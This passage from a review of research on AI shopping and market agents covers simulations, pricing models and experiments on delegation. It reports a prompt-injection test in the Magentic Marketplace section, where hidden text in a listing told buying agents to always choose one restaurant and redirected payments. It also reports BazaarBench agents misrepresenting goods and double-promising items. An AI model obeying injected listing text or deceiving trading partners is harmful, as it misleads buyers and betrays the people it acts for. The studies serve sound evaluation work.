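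Assistance can also raise prices, depending on what shoppers could see before. Suppose the platform already hosted A and B, and the AI adds C. The assistant shows B to wealthy buyers alongside A and to thriftier buyers alongside C. B has only one price, so cutting it to win thrifty buyers from C would also reduce what wealthy buyers pay. When the distortion is strong enough and B's quality falls within a certain range, B's seller prefers to give up the thrifty buyers and charge more. A's seller then faces weaker price competition and raises its price too. People who still buy A or B pay more, while some who bought nothing before can now buy C. Average consumer surplus can rise or fall.

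These results come from a market with three products, no production costs and an AI that reads everyone's tastes perfectly, so the dollar figures don't apply to real shops. The reasoning about prices is more general. Whether AI strengthens competition depends on which products shoppers saw before and how readily they switched. Checking whether an assistant ranks products correctly is not enough to show whether its users will be better off.

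### Two meetings against unlimited search

Guo and colleagues assume that the AI has perfect information about each buyer's preferences. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, drops that assumption and studies searches for something as complicated as a spouse, an employee or a home. Dating platforms have begun to let AI stand-ins for their users talk to each other to find compatible pairs. A stand-in can meet far more candidates than a person can, but it represents that person imperfectly. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about AI imitations of particular people, similarly notes that a model can reproduce a population's behaviour well and still fail to reproduce an individual's.

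In Liang's model, a person is a list of k attributes, such as punctuality or sense of humour, and two people are a better match the closer they are on all of them. The person searching is at the centre, and everyone else is spread evenly within a distance of 1. Someone who searches in person meets m people at random and chooses the closest. On the AI platform, each person has an AI stand-in, whose attributes equal the real person's plus random errors. The platform picks the candidate whose stand-in is closest to the searcher's.

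With one attribute, the closest of m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away from the searcher, a distance that approaches zero as m grows. An AI platform with unlimited candidates can find a stand-in identical to the searcher's, but the person behind it will usually differ because errors in the stand-ins can hide a real difference, and a larger pool can't remove that gap. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats unlimited AI search, and that this number is two when there are enough attributes.

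The table gives average distances when the error on each attribute has a standard deviation of 0.1. Lower is better.

| Attributes | One random person | Better of two meetings | Unlimited AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.9950 | 0.9925 | 0.9934 |

At this level of accuracy, the result holds only with a great many attributes. Going from one attribute to ten makes the AI more valuable, because close matches become rare and a large pool helps to find them. The number of meetings needed to beat the AI rises from eight with one attribute to more than 2,000 with ten. With 200 attributes, two meetings are enough, but the advantage of meeting people is tiny because every method finds someone about as distant as a random stranger.

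The reversal also depends on how the model adds attributes. Everyone stays within a distance of 1, so people differ less on each attribute as more are added, while the error on each stays the same. With 200 attributes, people typically differ from the average by 0.07 on each, less than the error of 0.1, so the stand-ins contain very little information about anyone. If the errors were instead a small fixed fraction of the real differences, unlimited search would keep a large advantage regardless of the number of attributes.

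Liang's result is therefore best read as a warning about tastes that an agent can barely detect. A family may know within a minute that a house feels wrong without being able to explain why, and an agent that can't detect this won't make up for it by searching ten thousand listings. In the model, people must also choose between the two methods, but a family can combine them by using the agent for assistance. The agent rules out houses on attributes it can measure, such as size and price, and the family visits the rest.

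Liang also considers a platform that has more data about one group of people than another. Even if the groups are otherwise identical, the searcher is more likely to be matched with someone from the group the platform has more data about, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of attributes grows. A job applicant who guards their privacy could lose to an equally good one who doesn't. That gives applicants a reason to share more data than they would like because others do.

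### Measuring welfare when an agent chooses

Calculating consumer surplus in these models requires knowing what each product is worth to each buyer. Outside a model, economists usually have to infer this from what people choose, a method called revealed preference. This inference fails for the buyer who chose B over A. An economist who saw the purchase would conclude that A's extra quality was worth less than $190 to this buyer, when it was worth $315.

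Revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose, and people's mistakes caused problems for it long before AI. With delegation, choices also depend on a decision rule that belongs to somebody else and that outsiders can't see. If an agent favours a bicycle because the agent's provider earns a $40 commission, sales records will make that bicycle look like what buyers prefer. The agent's own estimates can be distorted in the same way, because an agent that infers its principal's tastes from past orders will, after a year of full delegation, be learning largely from its own decisions.

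*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how this affects taxation. A government can see what people earn but not how productive they are, so it can't tell a talented person working short hours from a less talented one working long hours. Economists have methods for setting income tax despite this, based on the distribution of incomes and how incomes respond to tax rates. These methods usually assume that workers choose their own hours in their own interest.

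That assumption simplifies the welfare calculation. Someone who chooses their hours well stops working when another hour would bring in about as much, after tax, as an hour off is worth. If a slightly higher tax then leads them to work an hour less, they lose the pay but gain an hour off worth almost exactly the same. The government can therefore ignore the effect of the shorter hours on the worker's welfare and count only the tax it collects or loses.

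The assumption fails if an AI agent picks the shifts, perhaps one supplied by a platform that wants more of them filled. Zhang and colleagues define an execution wedge, which measures how much better or worse off the worker would be with slightly more work:

wedge = U<sub>c</sub> × (1 − T′) + U<sub>ℓ</sub>/θ

U<sub>c</sub> is the benefit of another dollar to spend, T′ is the tax rate on the next dollar earned, U<sub>ℓ</sub> is the (negative) effect of more work on the worker's welfare, and θ is what the worker earns per hour. The wedge is zero if the agent chooses as the worker would have, negative if the agent has the worker work too much, and positive if it has the worker work too little.

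Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour and pays 20% tax on it, which leaves $20. A small tax rise leads the agent to book one hour less. In the table, a dollar of tax revenue counts the same as a dollar to the worker. The table leaves out the extra tax on the remaining hours because it only moves money from the worker to the government.

| What the hour off is worth | Change for the worker | Change in tax revenue | Total |
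|---|---|---|---|
| $26 (agent books too much work) | +$6 | −$5 | +$1 |
| $20 (agent chooses as the worker would) | $0 | −$5 | −$5 |
| $15 (agent books too little work) | −$5 | −$5 | −$10 |

In every row, the tax authority sees a worker who earned $25 less after taxes rose. It can't tell whether the response made people better or worse off, or therefore whether the tax rise was a good idea. Zhang and colleagues call such income welfare-opaque. They prove that two economies can have the same incomes and the same responses to tax while a reform helps people in one and harms them in the other, even if the government gives each person's welfare the same weight in both.

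In tests published in September 2026, the researchers ran five AI systems 4,500 times to see whether they differ in this way. Each system chose among work schedules that listed the hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. When the instructions were to serve the worker, the systems always picked the schedule with the highest score. When the instructions included a conflicting goal, Claude mostly still picked it, GLM mostly moved towards lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly towards higher ones, and Qwen went both ways. The researchers invented the workers and wrote the conflicting goals, so the tests are weak evidence of which way real agents lean. But they suggest that a government could not apply one correction to all AI systems.

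Zhang and colleagues propose that governments collect information about the agents as well as incomes. They suggest asking workers about their preferences, requiring providers to report what their agents pursue, and giving auditors access to the agents' records. Rough answers could be enough to establish that a response is beneficial, even if its exact value is unknown. If auditors found that the last hour booked typically left workers $6 to $10 worse off, then working one hour less, as in the example, would produce a total gain of $1 to $5.

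The most difficult item on that list is workers' preferences. A provider's reports and logs can show what an agent was built to do and what it did, but the wedge also depends on how much the worker values an hour off. Someone has to ask the worker, and a worker who delegated scheduling to avoid thinking about such questions may not have a ready answer.

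## Simulations: how AI buyers and whole agent markets perform

The formal models describe buyers and agents that follow a formula. To see how actual AI models behave in similar situations, researchers have built simulated shops and markets where AI models do the buying and often the selling. A simulation can repeat the same purchase thousands of times with one detail changed, and an agent's mistakes don't affect real customers.

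### One agent in one shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three AI models shop in a mock online store. The researchers randomised where products appeared on the page and which ones had badges, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. All three favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible person would. They also responded strongly to badges and to a product's position on the page.

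The first three rows of the table show how often a model picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The last two show how much more a seller could charge without losing sales.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
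| Price rise that the "Overall Pick" badge offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that a move from the second row to the first offsets | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |

The price figures come from a standard statistical model of choice, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score, and a higher score means a higher chance of selection. If a badge adds b to the score and the logarithm of the price has a weight of −p, then

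price rise the badge offsets = exp(b/p) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, b is 1.060 and p is 1.623, so the badge offsets a 92% price increase. If the same weights applied to bicycles, the agent would buy a bicycle as often at about $250 with the badge as at $130 without it.

These figures depend on how sensitive a model is to price as well as on how strongly the badge affects its choices. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures sellers' marketing cues in the same way, warns that a large price equivalent may only reflect low sensitivity to price, not a strong cue. It also found a strong bias towards the first option.

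Following a badge can be reasonable, because on a real site the platform may award it to better products. The agents had no way of knowing that this shop gave out badges at random. But the result means that whoever awards the badges and orders the page, usually the platform, has a good deal of control over what the agent buys. The platform may earn more from some products than from others.

The buyer can take back only some of this authority by giving better instructions. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, it made little difference. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position bias remained. The bias also remained when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page, so it doesn't come from how they see a page.

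Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains, including 21.8 points for a mouse pad. Because the product and its price stayed the same, the seller took sales from rivals without benefiting the buyer, unless the new text helped the agent understand the product better.

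An agent can also choose badly because it doesn't check all the relevant information. A 250-gram bag of coffee at $6 costs $2.40 per 100 grams, while a 400-gram bag at $8 costs $2.00. An agent that checks the prices but not the weights will wrongly rate the first bag as the better deal. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models on choices like this. The models had to request each piece of information separately, and in some sessions each request carried a simulated cost of $10. The instructions either specified the lowest price per weight or used vaguer wording.

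| Share of sessions in which the model chose the lowest unit price | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't ask for the weight or for the cents in the price. Splitting dollars from cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the two together, and the models still sometimes didn't ask for the weight.

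The 29% is less bad than it looks, because few people would pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee, and an agent that treats the cost as real has good reason to skip the check. The comparison between the two instructions is more useful, since naming the goal raised the share of best choices from 29% to 83% at the same cost. Real agents aren't charged $10 for each check, but every extra page takes time and computing power, and the provider decides how much of each to use. A buyer who types "get me some good-value coffee" therefore lets the provider decide how thoroughly the agent searches.

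### A market of 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 agents act for customers and 300 act for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Delegation is full, so a customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays, all without consulting the customer.

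Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth, P is the price, and F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. V is twice the average price of the items. For an order that usually costs $20, V is therefore $40. A customer who pays $18 gains $22 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and loses $18 if it doesn't.

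Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that had access to only part of the information. When the agents had to search for themselves, most of the commercial models did better than a rule that bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about features the rule ignored, such as parking and seating. When the agents started from the three best matches, GPT-4.1 came very close to the highest possible total gain.

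AI buyers did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. Microsoft's own summary of the project, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate totals for all customers, out of a maximum of about 2,200.

| Customers' total gain | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

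GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 44%. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred and still did worse than it had with three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to write to unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive early and clutter the agent's working memory. This is a problem for the optimistic case for agents, which relies on their ability to consider far more options than a person can. Lucier and colleagues' proof that easier checks help buyers assumes that buyers make good use of what they learn.

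Depending on the model and the market, agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never took the third. GPT-4o took the first every time in some conditions. Customers lose nothing by this if the offers are equally good, so the percentages don't measure how much customers lost. The greater worry is that a restaurant would win more orders by answering a second faster than by cooking better or charging less, and would invest accordingly. A marketplace could largely remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, although some agents might then favour whichever came first in the list.

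Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in the description that looked like an instruction to the agent, such as an order to always choose their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the cheating business, and the customer would see an ordinary restaurant receipt.

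### When everyone sends an agent

None of these experiments varied how many people use agents, which is what matters in Shahidi and colleagues' example of job applicants who swamp employers. Krishnan and Imas, in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, vary it in a simulated market where customers look for contractors. Each customer has weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about each of six contractor attributes. The quality of a match is the contractor's score on those attributes, weighted by the customer's preferences, minus the cost of searching. Some jobs are easy to describe on a form, such as mounting a television, and others are hard, such as repairing a historic staircase.

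On a small scale, AI helped customers get better matches. They did better when they described what they wanted in their own words and a language model turned the description into weights than when they filled in a standard form. Most of the benefit came from the model's ability to extract more information from the customer's original description, although Krishnan and Imas had expected it to come from the model's follow-up questions.

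Once every customer had an agent that could write to contractors, requests rose to five times their earlier number, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%.

The fall in responses is larger than crowding alone would explain. Suppose contractors originally received 100 requests and answered 48. If they still answered 48 out of 500, the response rate would be nearly 10%. At 2% they answer only 10, so customers as a group get about a fifth as many replies. The extra requests prevent matches that would otherwise have happened, unlike in Shahidi and colleagues' example, where each employer still hires someone. The size of this effect depends on how much attention the simulated contractors have and how much of it each request takes up, and both are assumptions.

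Krishnan and Imas recovered most of the lost welfare by adding money and an exchange. This works in two ways. First, it reduces the number of messages. If 100 customers each have to talk to 100 contractors, there are 10,000 possible conversations. If each trader posts a price to a central exchange instead, 200 messages are enough. With an exchange, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of traders rather than its square.

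The second is that a price shows how much someone wants the job done. An agent that can write to fifty contractors for free will do so even if its customer is only mildly interested. Once it has to say what the job is worth, customers with little at stake drop out and contractors can spend their time on the rest. The job application fee mentioned earlier would discourage half-hearted applications in the same way, though it wouldn't help an employer identify the best applicant.

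Prices probably work less well in some of the markets where congestion is worst. As Krishnan and Imas themselves point out, an employer cares very much who takes the job, unlike someone selling oranges, who doesn't care who buys them. A price can't show an employer who the applicant is. People's offers also depend on how much money they have, so a rich customer with a minor problem can outbid a poor one with a leaking roof. The simulation is stronger evidence for charging for contractors' attention than for employers'.

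### Services the buyer cannot judge

A customer whose bicycle needs repair may not know, even afterwards, whether it needed a new gear system. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market like this, using the design of an earlier laboratory experiment with people.

Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap repair costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while a full repair costs 6 and fixes both. A fixed problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Experts can cheat by doing too little, by doing too much, or by charging for a full repair after doing a cheap one.

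In one version, customers can verify which repair the expert did, so an expert can't charge for a repair they didn't do. A careful customer can work out from the prices whether the expert will be honest. If an expert charges 4 for the cheap repair and 8 for the full one, the profit is 2 either way. The expert has no reason to cheat, and the customer gains 10 − 6 = 4 on average. If the expert instead charges 4 and 7, the cheap repair earns 2 and the full repair only 1, so a selfish expert always does the cheap one. The problem then remains half the time, and the customer gains 5 − 4 = 1 on average, which is less than they would get by staying away.

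The GPT-5.1 customers looked at how high the prices were, not at the incentives those prices gave the expert. When each market ran only once, most customers stayed out unless experts were liable for fixing the problem or were instructed to value the overall gain. When the market ran for 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers took part, but the cheating continued. Letting customers recognise experts who had treated them badly before made little difference.

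Compared with the earlier experiment with people, AI customers took part more often, prices were lower, and a few experts got more of the business. Verification and reputation helped less reliably than they had with people, and sometimes made things worse. Changing the experts' instructions helped most. Experts told to care about unequal payoffs or the total gain rarely cheated, although the first group did more unnecessary repairs.

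That remedy is hard to use because the customer doesn't write the expert's instructions. A repair shop could advertise that it puts customers first while telling its agent to maximise profit. Liability doesn't depend on those instructions, but someone must be able to prove that the repair failed. Both results come from one model, and another model's choices might depend on the markups.

### Sellers who respond to assistants

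In most of these simulations, sellers can't change their prices once they see how the agents behave. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, let them do so in a simulated car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers. The sellers charge about $70 a day for a car that costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters can avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other is a charge of up to $12 for a preselected add-on, which an assistant can cancel online. A renter who fails to book a car takes taxis for $120.

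Half of the renters received an assistant. In one version the assistant only advised, which counts as assistance. In the other it could also cancel the add-on once the renter had approved its plan, which is close to approval. A tenth of the renters never got an assistant, so that Huang and Xiao could see how people without one fare. They ran each market with and without assistants, and with sellers who could and could not adapt. A Qwen model played the renters and assistants, and a Gemma model played the sellers.

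A test run before the market simulations measured what the assistant added. Without an assistant, the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. This rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them and 93% with one that only gave advice. The renters mostly needed a reminder and a plan, and giving the assistant the right to act added little. In the ten markets that included both versions, renters who got only advice saved at least as much as those whose assistant could cancel. This is encouraging for people who want to keep the final decision, but real renters may not follow advice as faithfully as the simulated ones did.

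Economic theory predicts that other customers will pay for these savings. If every renter has been paying a $10 fee and half find a way to avoid it, sellers lose an average of $5 per renter. Because competition has already driven profits to zero, sellers raise the daily rate by $5. Renters without an assistant then pay both the higher rate and the fee. Huang and Xiao made a more detailed forecast by simulating sellers that followed fixed rules, then compared it with 30 markets in which language models made the decisions.

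| Per renter per day, after sellers adapt | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for renters with an assistant | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Extra cost for renters without an assistant | $3.60 | $0.38 (−$0.56 to $1.32) |

Renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond, and kept about two-thirds of that, $8.70, when sellers could. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car. Sellers could recover much of the savings on bills by raising the rate, but hardly any of the gain from extra bookings. An assistant that mainly helps people avoid fees may therefore become less valuable as more people use it, while one that helps them complete a booking stays useful.

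Renters without an assistant paid little or nothing extra because sellers also cut the fees. A seller can't see who has an assistant, so when it drops a fee, it drops it for everyone. In the first ten markets, these renters appeared to pay an extra $1.71 a day, but 20 further markets showed no such cost. The range in the table still allows for an extra cost of about $1.30.

This result depends heavily on the sellers. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the model that played the sellers, 87% of offers had no fees. In another test, they let the sellers' pricing software set the fees, and the share of offers without fees rose from 19% to 89%. Over the whole run, renters with an assistant then saved $5.10 a day instead of $10.40, since there were few fees left to avoid. Across seven versions of the market, people without an assistant tended to do worse when sellers had initially relied more on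 fees, but only the results at the two extremes were statistically clear.

Sellers can also respond by making cancelling harder. When renters could cancel only by phone, at most 13% of those with an assistant cancelled in time. A rule requiring sellers to accept online cancellations, including those made by a customer's agent, would protect more of the gain than a better assistant would.

### Why an accurate buyer can leave people worse off

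Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, gives two reasons why a more accurate AI may not be better for the buyer. The simpler one is that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose three options are worth 100, 99 and 0. An agent that picks the best one 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets 90 on average. An agent that picks the best one only 80% of the time but otherwise picks the second-best gets 99.8.

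The other reason is that sellers choose their prices with the buyer's mistakes in mind. Ning simulates two sellers of monthly subscriptions. Each adds a markup of 0, 4 or 8 a month and describes its charges in one of three ways, from plain wording to wording that requires unit conversions. The wording doesn't change the actual charges. Ning tests all 81 combinations of the two sellers' choices in 48 scenarios with different usage, fees and values.

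The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with one of two kinds of help. In the calculator version, the model turns each contract into a calculation, and ordinary software does the arithmetic and picks the better offer. In the verified-total version, the model receives the correct total price of each contract and picks the offer itself.

| | Calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best choices | 84.00% | 68.57% |
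| Consumer surplus if all 81 combinations are equally likely | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| Consumer surplus if sellers choose | 32.92 | 53.06 |
| Sellers' profit if sellers choose | 49.43 | 34.92 |
| Total surplus if sellers choose | 82.34 | 87.98 |

The calculator wins when the set of offers is fixed but loses when sellers choose what to offer. For the bottom three rows, Ning looked for correlated equilibria, which are patterns of seller behaviour where neither seller can profit by deviating alone, and used the one that was worst for consumers.

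The difference comes from how a price cut affects the seller's profit. Suppose the rival has a markup of 4 and both sellers use the middle level of complexity. If a seller cuts its markup from 4 to 0, its average profit falls from 28.23 to 20.40 with the calculator buyer. With a buyer that has verified totals, the same cut by a seller that uses plain wording raises its profit from 31.87 to 34.20. The calculator buyer makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes reward higher prices. In one scenario it added correctly but left charges out of both sums, so it chose a contract worth 60 to the consumer over one worth 121.2.

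Consumers are 20.14 better off with verified totals than with the calculator. About 14.5 of that would otherwise have gone to sellers, and only 5.6 is new surplus. The comparison treats the verified totals as free, although somebody would have to read the contracts, keep the totals up to date and settle disputes.

Ning's finding is better evidence that the ranking can reverse than of how often it does. When Ning fixed the sellers' behaviour using 32 scenarios and tested it on the other 16, verified totals were ahead by 25.51, with a 95% interval of 10.69 to 42.08. But recalculating the sellers' behaviour for different samples of scenarios gave a range from −13.32 to 33.77, which includes zero. Ning also proves that sellers would have no reason to complicate their wording if the agent always compared prices perfectly. A much stronger model with a calculator might come close to doing so.

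By a different route, Ning's simulation supports Guo and colleagues' point that accuracy alone doesn't show whether buyers will be better off.

### Agents that promise what they do not have

The agents described so far have mostly harmed the people they work for, but agents can also harm strangers. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace in which 100 agents list goods, haggle and rate each other on behalf of their users. After 30 simulated days, the model being tested takes over 20 of the agents, and the market runs for another week. The researchers tested five models in three such markets.

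The platform records what each agent owns and what condition it is in, so Wang and colleagues can check what agents say. They look for six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item that the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a deal before inspection or delivery
- sharing personal details or moving the deal off the platform
- making false claims about reputation

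The ordinary instructions told agents to be truthful, list only what they owned and keep personal information private, but all five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of the deals that agents agreed on, 27% went through and involved at least one failure by a tested agent. Some of these failures happen because the platform, unlike an online shop, doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. Reserving items would prevent many double promises.

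Wang and colleagues then gave the agents targets and deadlines for buying and selling. Attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107, although the instructions didn't ask agents to break the rules. Part of the increase reflects more trading, since the number of agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, but attempts per 100 deals also rose, from about 4.9 to 5.6. A user who writes "sell this by Friday" therefore slightly increases the risk for buyers, probably without realising it.

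In a third version, the instructions told agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't have. The share of sellers' deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. It rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5.

Cheating raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of things the sellers never had. These agents were doing what their principals asked, so aligning them better with their principals would not help. Buyers bear the cost, and so do honest sellers if buyers stop trusting the market.

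Letting buyers inspect an item before confirming the deal is a simple safeguard that removes most of the profit from cheating. Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings assuming that these buyers notice the problem and refuse to pay. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat, a difference of 53 cents. The real difference would be larger, because buyers miss some problems and can't inspect posted goods until they arrive. Holding the payment until the buyer has checked the goods would extend the same protection to posted items.

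### Assigned preferences, artificial sellers and old models

All of these simulations assign people their preferences. A *Magentic Marketplace* customer who wants outdoor seating gets no value from a meal without it, while a real customer might sit inside for a few dollars less. The customer's agent also starts with a full description of what the customer wants. No customer here leaves out a detail, as the buyer who forgot to mention their height did, so the simulations measure only how well agents carry out instructions, not how well people give them.

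Simulated people can also behave unlike real ones. Huang and Xiao's simulated renters read the terms on most days, but in a field study Huang and Xiao cite, only 0.1% to 1% of online shoppers opened a licence agreement. They had decided in advance that this much reading would disqualify the model, but they went ahead under a fallback plan and limited their conclusions to people who read the terms but fail to act on them. Most real customers don't read the terms, so an assistant that reads for them could be worth more or less than it was in this simulation.

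The sellers are artificial too. Some follow fixed rules and others are language models, and both can do only what the researchers allow. Ning's sellers, for example, can't price below cost. A real company could change the product, block the agents, leave the market or use pricing software that learns not to compete. Huang and Xiao's results changed when they replaced one seller model with another, so they could well change again with a company run by human managers.

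Finally, each figure applies only to the model version tested. Allouah and colleagues found that updating a model could drastically change which products it bought, even when the shop stayed the same. Most of the models in their study and in *Magentic Marketplace* date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, which probably lack some of their faults. Allouah and colleagues saw agents improve over time at simple tasks with one clearly best choice, but the position bias persisted and changed from version to version. A listing written to suit one model may therefore suddenly stop working for the seller, and an agent that has chosen well for months may start choosing differently after an update the buyer never asked for.

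Simulations are therefore more reliable for comparing two designs under the same conditions, such as a market with and without prices, than for predicting how much money people will save. Trials with real belongings, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, avoid assigned preferences, but they are small and too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

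## Experiments: how well do people instruct and predict their agents?

Real customers, unlike those in the simulations, have to write their own instructions. They also have to predict what an agent will do with those instructions before deciding whether to use one. Several experiments test how well people do both, usually paying them according to the results.

### Telling an agent what you want, or showing it

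In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared AI agents that learn a person's preferences from written instructions with agents that learn them from the person's past choices. Between February and April 2026, 296 US adults completed the online experiment, and the analysis covers 267 of them. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang used to check the agents' predictions.

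Participants earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5. The bonus came from one lottery drawn at random. An agent had chosen that lottery three times out of four, so poor instructions could cost participants money. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

| Share of new choices predicted correctly | All | Easy | Hard | Designed to reveal inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From past choices | 74% | 99% | 69% | 70% |
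| From written instructions | 71% | 95% | 66% | 66% |

The difference between using a person's instructions and using their past choices is less than half a question out of 13. But an agent given no information about the person got 65% right, so the instructions added only 6 percentage points, while the choices added 9. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they weren't from easy questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

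The agent made good use of the choices it saw. For comparison, a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new ones. Most of the shortfall with instructions came from how people wrote them. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, based on the person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. GPT-5.4 gave similar results overall, although the instructions it wrote were no better than people's.

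Some preferences are also harder to explain. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference shouldn't change. Many people do reverse their preference, and to instruct an agent properly they would have to explain how they feel about certainty as well as risk. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices. For people with no reversals, the two methods did not differ significantly.

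Agents given people's past choices worked better for 46% of people, agents given instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked participants which agent they wanted to use. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that was better for them, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. A provider that lets customers decide how its agent learns about them therefore can't assume they will choose well.

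The provider also influences which source an agent follows when the two disagree. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A customer who has always bought cheap bicycles and now asks for a comfortable one might get different bicycles from the two models.

### What people expect an agent to choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people can predict what an AI would choose for them. In January 2025 they recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants earned $4.15 on average, including a fixed $2.70.

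Participants first made nine decisions of their own about risk, waiting for money, sharing with strangers and playing strategic games. In one, they could bet up to 20 cents on a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times the stake. They then predicted what the chatbot GPT-4o had chosen, on average, when asked to decide for a human user with no information about the user's tastes. Each prediction within 10% of the right answer earned 10 cents.

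People made two kinds of error when predicting an AI's choices. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting an AI to choose more like people in general than it does. In every problem where He and colleagues could compare them, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Self-projection means expecting the AI to choose as you would. People who bet more themselves tended to predict that the chatbot would bet more, even though they were all predicting the same answer.

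In September 2025, another 300 people predicted what other participants would choose. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate. Assuming that others resemble oneself leads to smaller errors when the others are human. He and colleagues found no evidence that regular AI users predicted GPT-4o better or projected less.

Both errors can lead people to delegate too much. In a formal model by He and colleagues, a better AI can then make its users worse off. Suppose someone has to decide how much to spend on something and finds it too much trouble to look into the details. Their own guess is typically off by $10. An AI would overspend by $22, but they expect only half that, $11, so they decide for themselves. An update reduces the overspending to $18. The person now expects a $9 error, so they delegate the decision and end up off by $18 instead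 of $10.

Self-projection can also leave people with slightly unusual tastes worse off than people with very unusual tastes. They may wrongly think that the AI shares their tastes and let it decide, while people with very unusual tastes realise that it doesn't and decide for themselves.

The model covers a single decision, so nobody in it can notice an $18 mistake and stop delegating. GPT-4o is also old, and newer AI models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is likely to outlast such improvements, because it appears whenever people with different tastes try to predict the same answer. If an agent learned each user's tastes, people would be more accurate in expecting it to choose as they would, but they could still overestimate how much it had learned.

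### The same car and the same goal, with different results

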